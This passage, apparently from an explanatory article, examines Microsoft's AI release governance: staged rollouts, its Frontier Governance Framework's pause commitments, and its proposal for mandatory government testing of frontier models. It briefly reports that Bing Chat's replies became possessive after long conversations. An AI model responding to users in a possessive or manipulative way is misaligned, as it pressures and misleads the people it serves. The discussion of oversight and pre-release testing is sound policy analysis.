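Some of these products took months to reach everyone. Cowork, for example, entered an early-access programme in late March 2026 and became generally available in June. Microsoft describes this staged release as a planned way to collect feedback and does not say that a reviewer required it. Bing Chat also had a limited release, so this caution was not new.

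Microsoft has rules that could stop a product. Its Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, covers the most capable models and dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Microsoft has promised to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot reduce enough. The team behind a chatbot on Microsoft's own website also halts deployment if the chatbot fails its tests. But Microsoft has not described using either rule to hold back a major product.

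The lack of examples is weak evidence that reviews never stop anything, because a company has little reason to publicise a product it abandoned. But Microsoft could publish, without naming products, the number of releases that its experts sent back or delayed. If 2% of the nearly 2,500 cases in a year had to wait, that would be about 50 launches.

### Government testing alongside Microsoft's own

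In December 2026 Microsoft argued that companies' own tests are not enough for the most advanced models. Its *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes three layers: rigorous testing by the developer, assessment by qualified outsiders, and government testing for the most serious risks. Frontier models would have to undergo the government's test before release. Microsoft also wrote that some capabilities might become too consequential to leave to "unilateral private decision-making".

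This position is significant because Microsoft has spent years promoting its internal reviews. The company already works with government testing institutes in the United States and Britain, but under voluntary agreements. A legal requirement would also serve Microsoft's commercial interests by binding competitors that test less. That doesn't make the argument wrong, particularly as Microsoft would have to submit its own frontier models.

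Government testing would not necessarily have prevented Bing Chat's outbursts. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2022, but a government laboratory testing whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks could easily have approved a chatbot whose replies became possessive after twenty questions. The Indian trial is a better argument for the proposal. The joint review that Microsoft reportedly failed to complete there was required only by an agreement between two companies. If the law had required a government test, releasing the model before that test would have been illegal.
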